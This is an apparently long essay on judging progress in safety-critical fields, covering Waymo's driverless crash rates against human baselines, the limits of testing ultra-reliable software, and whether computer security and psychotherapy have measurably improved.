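By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages it publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
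|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag released in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Waymo adjusts the crash rates for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about a third of them go unreported to the police.

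Waymo has an interest in the result, so outside checks are important. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is one such check, made for an institute that American insurers fund. The researchers read the crash reports that companies must send to the government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard, and most of the others were trivial. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The judgements were subjective, and the researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage. But *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that a comparison based on insurance claims also found substantial reductions.

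Nearly half the Waymo cars in Teoh's sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. This probably explains only a small part of the difference in injury crashes, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag were down by as much as crashes with injuries.

Both comparisons include drunk, tired and distracted drivers in the human baseline. That baseline suits predicting what will happen if Waymo's cars replace average traffic, but not finding out whether they drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that even if the cars turn out to be safer, there are many better ways to prevent road deaths. Waymo replies that the industry is privately funded, so a city does not have to choose between driverless taxis and safer streets.

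There are enough data to conclude that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on ordinary streets in these cities, and the difference is much too large to be luck.

Waymo has not yet driven far enough to show that its cars are involved in no more deaths per mile than human drivers. It is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. A crash report to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, records a death in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, after a collision between a motorcycle and a Waymo car. According to the company's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), the car was waiting for a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit it from behind, and another vehicle then struck the rider and drove away. The Waymo car does not seem to have been at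 fault, but the human baseline counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one has to count too. With one death, the distance needed rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

However, that calculation is somewhat unfair to Waymo. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

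Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. If only one was fatal, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have so few fatal crashes less than 2% of the time, or about 15% of the time if all three were fatal. These estimates are rough because Teoh's data cover slightly different places and years. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

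The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence than the combined total. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries where human drivers would have had about two. The company reports this as a 100% reduction, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have the same result by luck about one time in seven. Other companies' cars may be better or worse, and most of those companies do not publish their mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

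A bad software update or a successful cyberattack could also affect Waymo's whole fleet at once, whereas millions of human drivers do not all make the same mistake on the same day. Waymo's average crash rate barely reflects this risk because it combines miles driven by many versions of the software.

### One failure in a billion hours

Designers of aircraft controls have to meet a much stricter standard. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the usual requirement for critical systems on airliners as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If one system on each aircraft just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the standard would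 take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years on a single computer.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure of a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait is over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

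Finding and fixing faults, then extrapolating from the improvement, would still require too much testing, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first and the ones that remain are harder and harder to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second and less than 0.1% after the sixth. At that pace of improvement, it would meet the airliner standard after the 23rd repair, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault alone.

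Littlewood and Strigini observed the same diminishing returns in their data. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so after each one testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the program as much as they did.

Testing is more useful for systems that seldom have to act. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail no more than once in 1,000 emergencies. By the rule of three, engineers could show this with 3,000 failure-free simulated emergencies, if these resembled real ones. Engineers can't test flight-control software this way, because it responds to new inputs ten or more times a second throughout a flight.

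Kalra and Paddock reached much the same conclusion about cars as these older papers had about aircraft, although Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that they cite neither paper. This does not mean that the systems are unsafe. An aircraft's software may well meet its requirement, but nobody can demonstrate this by testing alone before the aircraft enters service.

### What engineers use instead

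A field can instead count events that come before harm and happen more often. Airlines' reports of jammed satellite navigation rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025. Reports of spoofing, in which a false signal gives an aircraft the wrong position, rose by 193%. The industry can use these figures to detect a growing hazard without waiting for a crash.

Such early indicators measure reporting as well as danger. An airline will seem to have become more dangerous if it starts to encourage reports, and safer if it punishes pilots for admitting mistakes. Minor events also may not fall at the same rate as serious ones. Over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, crashes that the police would record were 55% below the human rate, but crashes with injuries were 80% below it. Using the more common crashes as a guide would have underestimated the reduction in crashes with injuries. Counting minor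 events can also overstate progress, because an airline that greatly reduces minor scrapes on the ground may have done nothing about cracks in its wings.

Accidents can reveal faults that no indicator was tracking, but only if someone investigates them properly. IATA found that, for accidents from 2019 to 2023, states had completed only 63% of the reports in line with their treaty obligations.

Before a system goes into service, its makers may also write a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough for a particular use. They start from a claim such as "these cars pose no unreasonable risk on the streets of Phoenix", divide it into claims about particular hazards, set a standard for each and present evidence that the system meets it. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release a new version of its software, and later uses the crash data to check whether the process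 works. A good safety case lets critics see which assumptions the conclusion depends on. It can also combine tests, simulations and analysis of the design, none of which would be enough alone.

But the people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, and they can only argue about hazards they have thought of. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had been flying for 30 years. Thirty years of flying by a small fleet was good evidence against common faults but, by the rule of three, poor evidence against a rare one.

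Engineers can also allow a margin for what they don't know. An airliner's structure must bear one and a half times the greatest load its designers expect in service. This protects passengers against weaker metal or stronger gusts than the designers assumed, even if nobody can say how likely either is. But a margin against one kind of load may not help against another. The Comet's cabin had a margin against high pressure but not against repeated flights.

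Safety margins are also much less useful for software. A bridge that holds 20 tonnes will hold 19, but a program that handles the number 20 correctly may fail on 19. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software fails because of particular combinations of events, not because a measurable stress becomes too great. They thought engineers could demonstrate higher reliability by combining different kinds of evidence, but nowhere near a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

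It is therefore often reasonable to believe that a system is very safe without being able to prove exactly how safe it is. A field makes progress on this problem when its indicators turn out to predict accidents, or when outside critics find fewer flaws in its safety cases. This evidence is less convincing than a long record of use, but it is available sooner.

### When the hazard grows faster than the protection

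So far the baseline has been a rate, such as deaths per mile. The total amount of harm also depends on how many miles people drive. In general,

expected harm = number of exposures × chance that the protection fails each time.

Suppose that the protection against some hazard becomes ten times more reliable over a decade, while people's exposure to the hazard grows fiftyfold.

| | Start of decade | End of decade |
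|---|---|---|
| Exposures per year | 1 million | 50 million |
| Chance that protection fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harmful events per year | 100 | 500 |

Harm has risen fivefold, even though the field has progressed in the sense that each exposure is ten times safer. With the old protection, 50 million exposures would have led to 5,000 harmful events a year, so the improvement prevents 4,500. But the field has fallen behind the hazard, which grew faster than the protection improved. To keep harm at 100 events a year, the protection could have failed no more than once in 500,000 exposures.

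People need different figures for different decisions. A traveller deciding whether to take a flight should look at the risk per flight. A hospital that treats the injured needs to know the total, because it will need five times as many beds however much protection has improved.

The claim that the field prevented 4,500 events assumes that exposure would have grown anyway. If people took up the activity only because it had become safer, then without the improvement there would still be 1 million exposures and 100 harmful events a year. In that case, the field's work would have added 400 harmful events a year, along with whatever people gained from the other 49 million exposures. Evaluators should therefore ask why exposure grew before crediting a field with preventing harm.

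Teoh and colleagues raise the possibility that the benefits of driverless taxis could shrink or even reverse if the taxis put more traffic on the roads. Waymo answers that its cars would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% to cancel a reduction in crashes of more than 80%. Waymo understates its case. If its cars have a fifth as many crashes per mile, they would have to drive five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the number of crashes returned to its original level.

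Counting harmful events makes sense only if people can recover from each one. If a single failure would be irreparable, as some writers fear with advanced AI, the important figure is the chance that it ever happens. If the annual chance rose from 1% to 5%, the chance of a disaster within 20 years would rise from about 18% to about 64%.

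## Has computer security failed because it has no laws?

Computer security differs from bridge building because attackers look for a way round every new defence, while a storm does not change in response to a stronger bridge. In 2010 the US Department of Defense complained that its approach to security had met with limited success and become an arms race. The department wrote that it was hard even to tell whether a change to a network had made it more or less secure. It wanted to know whether security could become a science, and whether there were laws of nature to build it on.

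In *Science of Cyber-Security* (2010), JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, found no intrinsic laws of nature in computer security, because people build the world of computers and the threats in it keep changing. JASON called security an applied science and thought the field most needed a common language and repeatable experiments. It also pointed out that no measure of security can account for kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet.

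Defenders of computer systems mostly prepare for attacks they know about, so new kinds of attack tend to succeed. In *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity*, Schneider (2011) therefore called for a body of laws that developers could use to predict the consequences of their design choices. The laws would have to outlast any particular technology or attack and still apply to real systems. Schneider did not expect them to end the problem. He compared security to medicine, where new diseases appear and old drugs stop working, but basic science still helps.

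Later in 2011, a US government research plan set a ten-year target for developing such laws. That period ended in 2021, but *Guarantees in Security* (2024) still cites Schneider's laws as something researchers ought to construct. By this standard, the field has missed its goal.

### What would a law of security look like?

A typical law of Schneider's would be that a certain kind of defence enforces a certain kind of policy despite a certain kind of attack. A policy is a rule about what a system must or must not do.

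He had already proved one himself. It concerns reference monitors, such as firewalls, which check each operation before it happens and can block it. According to the law, a reference monitor can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite point in a single run of a program. It can enforce "never delete this file" but not "reveal nothing about the secret number." Suppose the secret number is 4 and a program prints 4. To tell whether the program leaked the secret, we would need to know what it would have printed in a different run, where the secret was 7. A monitor could enforce a stricter rule, such as printing nothing after reading the secret, but it would also block harmless programs. The law applies to every reference monitor, including those nobody has built yet.

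Schneider's other example contrasts accidents with attacks. Engineers can protect a system against random breakdowns by running three copies and going with the majority. If each copy fails independently one time in 1,000, two or more fail together only about three times in a million. Running copies does little to stop an attacker, because they all run the same code, so an attack that works on one will usually work on the other two. A program called an obfuscator rearranges the internal layout of each copy according to a secret key, so that an attack written for one layout is unlikely to work on another.

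Schneider and Riccardo Pucella compared the attacks that obfuscators stop with those that type checking stops. Type checking prevents a program from, for example, treating a number as an address in memory. They did not have to list the attacks, so their results will still hold when someone invents a new one. But the results only compare the two defences and do not show how many attacks either would stop in practice.

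Schneider thought cryptography came closest to the science he wanted, because cryptographers state exactly what an attacker can do and know, and then prove what follows. His own laws are also theorems, which are certain because they follow from definitions. But someone still has to examine a particular firewall to find out whether it fits the definition of a reference monitor.

### What can a proof show about a real system?

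Herley and van Oorschot argued in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017) that security researchers often confuse two kinds of claim. Deductive claims follow with certainty from definitions and assumptions, while inductive claims generalise from observations, and a new observation can always prove them wrong. The claim that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key is true by definition if "more secure" means "longer". If it means that fewer people will suffer break-ins, the claim needs evidence, because it depends on what attackers do, and a longer key does not stop an attacker who steals it.

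The confusion has practical consequences. Researchers had proved that a version of SSH, a system for logging in to distant computers, was secure. Others then broke it by sending the receiving computer small pieces of encrypted text and watching how it reacted to errors. The proof was correct, but its model of SSH left out the different ways real programs report errors. Something similar happened in the American standards agency NIST's competition for a new encryption standard. Its *Status Report on the First Round* describes an entry called DFC, which came with a proof that it resisted some forms of attack. Other researchers found attacks outside the proof's model that worked on simplified versions of DFC.

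Some cryptographers argue that only a proof can show that an attack is impossible, since no number of failed attacks could. Herley and van Oorschot answer that a proof cannot show this about a real system either, because someone has to check by observation that the system matches the model. They do value proofs, because a proof narrows the doubt to a few assumptions, so people know where to look when something goes wrong.

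Herley and van Oorschot also warn against envying physics. Computers and attackers change faster than atoms do, and most sciences, including much of biology, manage without laws like those of physics. So they would not count the lack of such laws as a failure. Their main complaint is that the field recommends many precautions without finding out whether they work.

### Can anyone show that a precaution is unnecessary?

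Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gave a logical reason why useless precautions tend to accumulate. Suppose an expert claims that a password must contain a special character to be secure, and that "secure" means nobody will ever guess it. Refuting the claim would require finding a secure password without a special character. But no observation can show that a password is secure, because an attacker may still guess it tomorrow, so no observation can refute the claim. The opposite claim, that a special character is enough to make a password secure, can be refuted by guessing one password that contains a special character. Evidence can therefore show that people need more precautions, but never that they need fewer.

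The weaker claim that a precaution "improves security" is also hard to refute. If people who follow the advice suffer as many break-ins as people who ignore it, a defender can reply that the kind of attack it guards against has not happened yet, just as lifeboats make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks.

The argument is valid, but it depends on the word "ever". Herley notes that he used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. His experience would refute the claim that someone always guesses such a password within ten years, but not the claim that someone eventually will.

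Naming the attack also makes a claim testable. Suppose the claim is that a password needs a mixture of characters to have a good chance of surviving an attacker who can make 10¹⁴ guesses. An ordinary English keyboard has 95 characters, so a random eight-character password has 95⁸, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵, possibilities, and the attacker has a 1.5% chance of guessing it. A random password of twelve lower-case letters has 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, possibilities, and the attacker's chance is 0.1%. The mixture is therefore unnecessary against this attack. Herley accepts that people can refute claims about a defined goal in this way. But the calculation doesn't show how often anyone makes 10¹⁴ guesses, and it is irrelevant to an attacker who tricks people into typing their passwords on a fake website.

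To learn whether a precaution reduces actual harm, researchers need to compare people who take it with people who do not, which can require a lot of data. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, the rule of three implies that researchers would need 3 million user-years without a single case to show that even a perfect defence was better than none.

It is often easier to test the reason given for the precaution. Experts began to recommend digits and special characters in the late 1970s because they expected people to respond by choosing passwords that looked random. Herley and van Oorschot found few attempts to check this over the next three decades. When researchers did check, they found that the rules did not have the expected effect. Another team studied the rule that people must change their passwords regularly, and showed that many new passwords were easy to guess from the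 old ones. In 2017 NIST advised organisations to drop both rules.

These researchers changed the official advice just by showing that the precautions did not do what their supporters said they would, without having to find a password that would be secure for ever. Herley's logic is therefore right, but he is too pessimistic about what happens in practice. Still, the change took nearly forty years, and people bore the burden of the old advice in the meantime. Herley cites a calculation that following the usual advice for 100 accounts, with a different random password of modest strength for each, would be equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of π.

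The password rules lasted so long because hardly anyone tested them. A large collection of real passwords and a program to guess them were enough to discover the mistake, without a body of laws.

### Is security already a science?

Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, reply to five common complaints about the field.

| Complaint | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Experiments are impossible | Careful observation can be enough. Meteorologists cannot create hurricanes to study them. |
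| Nobody can reproduce the results | There are at least eight kinds of reproduction, and other sciences also struggle to achieve them all. |
| There are no laws of nature | Biologists explain things by mechanisms, that is, by how the parts of something work together. |
| There is no common language | Theoretical and experimental physicists do not share one either. They translate for each other. |
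| It is "just" engineering | Engineers build systems and scientists draw general knowledge from them. Security needs both. |

The answers about experiments and laws are convincing. Security researchers do run experiments, and these can produce useful results without any laws. In one, a meter that rated password strength led people to choose better passwords in the laboratory. The same researchers then tried the meter on people choosing passwords for an unimportant account in ordinary life, and it made no noticeable difference.

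JASON's request for a common language is more reasonable than the fourth answer suggests. Physicists in different specialities can translate each other's terms because each group uses its own consistently. If two security teams mean different things by "attack", neither can repeat the other's experiment. Spring and colleagues ask researchers to define their terms carefully, and doing so would address much of JASON's concern.

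Spring and colleagues criticise Herley and van Oorschot for relying on Karl Popper's view that scientific claims must be open to refutation. Philosophers have since found many problems with that view, and Spring and colleagues think it is more useful to ask how researchers can justify generalising from the cases they have studied. This criticism does not refute Herley's argument. He wrote that he did not need to take a side on what counts as science. He was concerned that people who cannot find out whether a precaution is useless will keep wasting resources on it, which is a problem whichever philosophy of science one accepts.

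Spring and colleagues conclude that security is already a science, partly because they define science broadly. Their definition includes an analyst who forms a hypothesis about a piece of malicious software and runs it to see what it does. Being scientific in this sense is little evidence that the field is making progress. They seem to recognise this, because they want to ask why a process produces unsatisfactory results instead of asking "is this process scientific?"

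Part of their answer is that knowledge about security is hard to generalise, since software changes, attackers adapt and defenders keep secrets from one another. Their question is better than the one it replaces, but it assumes that the results are unsatisfactory, which someone has to check by measuring them.

### Memory-safety flaws in Android

Nobody can measure the security of a whole system, but we can count flaws of a particular kind, such as memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or change memory it should not touch. If a program sets aside room for ten characters and a stranger sends it fifty, the extra forty may overwrite something important. A skilled attacker can use this to take control of the machine.

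Such flaws were consistently the largest source of vulnerabilities in Android, Google's phone software, from its first release, according to Android's documentation. There were 223 in 2019 and fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025 they fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

The number of memory-safety flaws is better evidence of progress than their share of all flaws. If a system has 50 memory-safety flaws every year, and the number of other flaws rises from 50 to 200, the share falls from 50% to 20% although nothing has improved. In Android, the number fell too, by more than three quarters in five years.

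Google attributes the fall mainly to a change of programming language. In the older languages C and C++, programmers have to avoid memory errors themselves. Google's programmers now write much of their new code in Rust, whose compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the machine) rejects code that could make such errors. Google (2025) reports that Android's Rust code has about a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++ code.

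Google is judging its own work, and the comparison is not perfect. Much of the C and C++ code is older, so people have had longer to find its flaws, and it may do more dangerous jobs. But these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of a thousand. Rust does not seem to have slowed the programmers down. They withdrew changes written in Rust only a quarter as often and spent 25% less time reviewing them. If these figures are right, Rust is better on all three counts, and programmers don't have to trade speed for security.

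This success fits Schneider's hopes better than his critics might expect. Programmers can switch off some of the compiler's checks in sections they mark as "unsafe". Outside those sections, Rust rules out memory errors whatever input an attacker sends, provided the compiler works correctly. That is close to a law in Schneider's sense, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it is much narrower than the laws he called for. In 2010, JASON had listed type theory, the mathematics behind such checks, among the most promising areas, and complained that developers had few practical tools based on it. Rust is such a tool, and the count of flaws shows that it helped.

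Fewer flaws do not necessarily mean less harm, because attackers can change their methods. Defenders once assumed that attackers who couldn't insert their own code into a program couldn't make it do anything malicious, but attackers learned to string together pieces of the program's legitimate code instead. Even a phone with no memory-safety flaws would not protect an owner who types a password into a fake banking site. Total losses can also rise while protection improves, if the hazard grows faster. The Android figures are strong evidence of progress against one important kind of flaw, but they can't show whether phone users are safer overall.

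### What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

Proving mathematically that a program has a certain property has traditionally been too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. Herley and van Oorschot reported a growing view that such proofs are worth the expense for programs of manageable size that a lot of security depends on.

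Nobody has to trust the author of such a proof, because a separate program can check each step. Schneider described this idea in 2011 as moving trust from one component to another. A program that finds proofs may be huge and hard to understand, but the program that checks them can be small and simple.

Suppose a proof shows that a program cannot make a memory error on any input of up to 16 bytes. Testing could not show this, because a 16-byte input can take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, too many for any computer to try. Within its scope, a proof therefore avoids the problem that makes very high reliability hard to show by testing.

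However, the proof in this example has a narrow scope and does not cover longer inputs. A program that never makes a memory error can still send a secret to the wrong person, unless someone has proved that it does not. People also have to check that the statement being proved means what they think it means, since a proof checker will accept a correct proof of a useless statement.

The proof also relies on a model of the computer, and attackers can exploit what the model leaves out. Schneider mentions researchers who recovered secret keys from a memory board by cooling it, and few programmers would have thought of temperature as an input to their software.

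The number of programs with proofs measures work done. To find out how much safer the proofs have made these programs, researchers could compare the flaws later found in them with those found in similar programs without proofs. *The HACMS program* describes a test of this kind on compilers. John Regehr and his colleagues generated random programs to look for mistakes in C compilers, and by 2011 they had found 325 bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a proof that it translates programs correctly. The bugs they found in CompCert were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. The team used about six years of computer time to look for a case in which CompCert's proved core translated a program wrongly, and found none. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding part.

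## Does psychology look better when judged by its treatments?

Clinical psychologists, like security researchers, have few general laws but recommend many methods to the public. If judging a field by its practical results were merely more lenient than judging it by its theories, a field with weak theories should look much better when judged by its treatments. Psychology is a good test of this because its theories have well-known critics and researchers have run hundreds of trials of its treatments.

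### Theories that fade away

The American clinical psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic complaint about psychology's theories in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), which dealt with "soft" areas such as clinical, social and personality psychology. He argued that in astronomy or genetics, scientists either build a theory into later work or abandon it when the facts go against it. In soft psychology, researchers take up a theory with enthusiasm, get inconsistent results, make excuses for the bad ones and eventually lose interest. One of his examples is "risky shift", the idea that groups take more risks than individuals. Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers on it from the 1960s and found that psychologists still did not know how real groups compare with individuals in taking risks. Meehl (1990) repeated the complaint but allowed for a few striking exceptions.

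He thought part of the trouble was that people are hard to study, and he listed twenty reasons. One is that small accidents can change the course of a life, and another is that statistical relationships depend on where researchers measure them. Suppose a psychological test correlates 0.50 with social class among schoolchildren in Duluth, but only 0.34 among Mexican-American students in Tucson. No theory predicts how much the figure should change between the two places, so the second result neither supports nor refutes the first.

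But Meehl also blamed the way psychologists tested their theories. They would predict that two groups differ, and count a statistically significant difference (one too large to be likely by chance) as support. Any two groups of people differ at least slightly on almost everything, so a large enough study will nearly always find a difference. Even if the theory also predicts which group will score higher, a worthless theory will be right about half the time. Meehl describes a reviewer who decides that a theory is doing rather well because seven results favour it and three don't. With very large samples, a worthless theory would do at least that well in about 17% of such reviews. Better instruments make it easier for a psychologist to confirm that two groups differ, whereas they make a physicist's test harder to pass, because a theory in physics usually predicts a definite value.

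A failed prediction doesn't prove a theory wrong either. In another of his examples, a psychologist who wants to know how social fear affects what people see uses a questionnaire to pick out shy young men, then hires an intimidating assistant to make them anxious. If the experiment finds no effect, the theory may be wrong, but the questionnaire may also have failed to pick out shy men, or the assistant may not have frightened them. Physicists have the same difficulty, but they usually have well-tested theories of how their instruments work.

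### Should psychologists expect to find laws?

In *Redefining Science*, Sanbonmatsu and Johnston (2019) accept that social and behavioural scientists have found fewer laws than physical scientists and have "worse" theories. They think this is mainly because the subject is more complex, and they reject the common explanation that the field is young. In their view, anyone who studies something complex faces an extreme trade-off between generality and precision. "People do more of what brings them rewards" is very general, but it doesn't tell a teacher what a particular child will find rewarding. A precise rule that works in one classroom may fail in the next.

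The difficulty of the subject is a good reason not to blame psychologists for lacking universal laws, but a weaker excuse for not settling a narrow question after 196 papers. Difficulty and weak tests can both be part of the explanation, since weak tests do more harm when the subject is difficult.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner gave psychology the more practical aim of predicting and controlling behaviour. Meehl imagines Skinner's followers replying to his criticisms that psychologists who can control what they study don't need significance tests, and that the tests don't help those who can't. Their view is close to Heather Douglas's standard of a growing power to predict and intervene. By that standard, Meehl thought most theories in soft psychology were "technologically worthless". But he admired the "remarkable technological power" of behaviour modification, in which therapists change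 behaviour directly, for example by rewarding what they want to encourage or by helping patients get used to something they fear.

Treatments are also easier to test than theories. If a farmer spreads potash on randomly chosen plots and they yield more corn than the others, the only sensible conclusion is that the potash made the difference. Meehl used this example to explain why significance tests suit agriculture better than psychology. The farmer concludes hardly more than he observed, whereas a difference between two groups of people usually has many possible explanations.

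A trial that assigns patients to a therapy at random is much more like the potash experiment than like a test of a theory of the mind. However, patients know whether they are having therapy, and some may feel better because they expect to. A health service also needs to know how much a therapy helps, which a significance test alone does not show.

### Do the treatments work?

In the 1950s the psychologist Hans Eysenck suggested that psychotherapy might not work at all. Researchers have since shown that many kinds do. They usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of treated and untreated patients, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual patients vary). If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random treated patient ends up better off than a random untreated one is

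Φ(*d*/√2),

where *d* is the effect size and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An effect size of 0 gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and an effect size of 0.5 gives 64%.

The evidence is strongest for depression. *Five decades of research on psychological treatments of depression* (2025), by Pim Cuijpers and colleagues, combined 562 randomised trials with 66,361 patients. Simply Psychology's article of the same title gives an average effect size of 0.67, or 0.49 in high-quality trials. This means that a randomly chosen treated patient has a 68% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen control patient, or 64% in high-quality trials. About half the trials tested cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients learn to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, but it was not clearly better than other therapies. *Cognitive behavior therapy for mental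 disorders in adults* (2025) concludes that CBT is probably also effective for anxiety, post-traumatic stress, obsessive-compulsive disorder and eating disorders.

Therapies show a larger benefit when they are compared with a waiting list than with ordinary care. In two reviews of trials with young people, therapies with good evidence behind them beat ordinary care by an effect size of only about 0.3. At that size, a randomly chosen patient who got the therapy has about a 58% chance of doing better than one who got ordinary care.

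Many therapies therefore work, in the sense that patients do better on average with them than without them. This benefit is useful, but researchers need statistics to detect it, so it falls well short of the control that Skinner wanted.

### Have the treatments improved?

A therapy could have worked equally well in 1980 and 2020. To test whether therapy had improved, Weisz, Kuppens and colleagues (2019), in *Are Psychotherapies for Young People Growing Stronger?*, collected 453 randomised trials from 1963 to 2016, with 31,933 participants. They estimated how therapy's effect size changed over time for four kinds of problem.

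| Problem | Trials | Average effect size | Change per year | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 151 | 0.66 | +0.005 | No |
| Depression | 53 | 0.30 | −0.013 | Yes |
| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 85 | 0.33 | −0.003 | No |
| Conduct problems, such as aggression | 164 | 0.50 | −0.008 | Yes |

Weisz and colleagues contrast this with childhood cancer, where recovery rates rose from less than 30% to more than 80% over fifty years of research.

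The trials don't establish that treatments for anxiety have improved, but they don't rule out a substantial improvement either. The margin of error runs from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.012 standard deviations a year, which would add up to almost half a standard deviation over forty years.

More recent work on conduct problems suggests the decline has stopped. Leijten, Melendez-Torres and colleagues (*Have parenting programs for disruptive child behavior become less effective?*, 2025) analysed 244 trials of programmes that teach parents to encourage good behaviour and avoid rewarding bad behaviour. The benefits shrank until about 2000 and have been stable since. On average, a family in a programme had about a 60% chance of doing better than a family that wasn't in one. There were few early trials, so the size of the initial fall is uncertain.

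Researchers have disagreed about whether cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) has become less effective for adult depression. Johnsen and Friborg (2015), in *The effects of cognitive behavioral therapy as an anti-depressive treatment is falling*, concluded that it had, based on 70 studies published between 1977 and 2014. Another team found 30 more trials and reanalysed the data in *The effects of cognitive behavioral therapy are not systematically falling*. The decline appeared in some analyses of a questionnaire that patients fill in, in few analyses of clinicians' ratings, and in none that compared treated patients with a control group. The team called the steady fall "most likely a spurious finding". Their reanalysis is good evidence against a decline, but not evidence of improvement. According to Xataka On's *50 Years of Research on Depression Therapy Have Revealed a Surprising Truth*,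 Cuijpers's team found no sign that therapies for depression had become more effective in fifty years.

### What could hide an improvement?

Effect sizes can stay flat while therapies improve if researchers start comparing the therapies with ordinary care instead of a waiting list. This kind of change seems to explain part of the fall in effect sizes for depression in young people. When Weisz and colleagues allowed for the type of control group, the decline shrank from 0.013 a year to 0.007 and was no longer significant.

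They also measured how much treated patients improved between the start and end of therapy, without comparing them to control groups. If tougher comparisons had hidden better treatments, this improvement should have grown over the years. It did not grow significantly for any of the four problems, and for depression it shrank. For conduct problems it stayed the same even though the gap between treated and untreated children narrowed. One possible explanation is that untreated children now do better than they used to, perhaps because their parents can find advice online.

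Better research methods could also hide progress, because careless trials tend to exaggerate benefits. In Cuijpers's data, the effect size was 0.21 lower in trials with a low risk of bias than in other trials. Suppose the share of low-risk trials rose from 10% to 50%. The average effect size would then fall by 0.4 × 0.21, or about 0.08, even if the therapies had not changed. If the average stayed flat instead, the therapies would have improved by about that much. *The effects of psychotherapy for adult depression are overestimated* reports that therapists had to treat two patients for one extra patient to benefit in the weaker trials, but eight in the best ones.

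This explanation is plausible for adult depression, but researchers have found little support for it where they have tested it. Leijten and colleagues found that trials of parenting programmes had become more rigorous and that some of the stricter methods were associated with smaller benefits, but allowing for these changes did not remove the early decline.

Patients may also have become harder to treat. Many trials now require a formal diagnosis, which could exclude milder cases, and young people may have new problems that the old therapies do not address. Weisz and colleagues found no sign that the diagnosis requirement affected the trends, though many trials did not give enough information to tell. The depression results were the opposite of what we would expect if patients had become harder to treat. Effects grew by 0.022 a year in trials with young people referred for treatment, and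 shrank by 0.026 a year in trials that recruited volunteers. Referred patients are the ones therapists normally see, so this is the most encouraging result in the study. However, it rests on only 19 trials and is one of about 50 such comparisons, of which two or three would look significant by chance.

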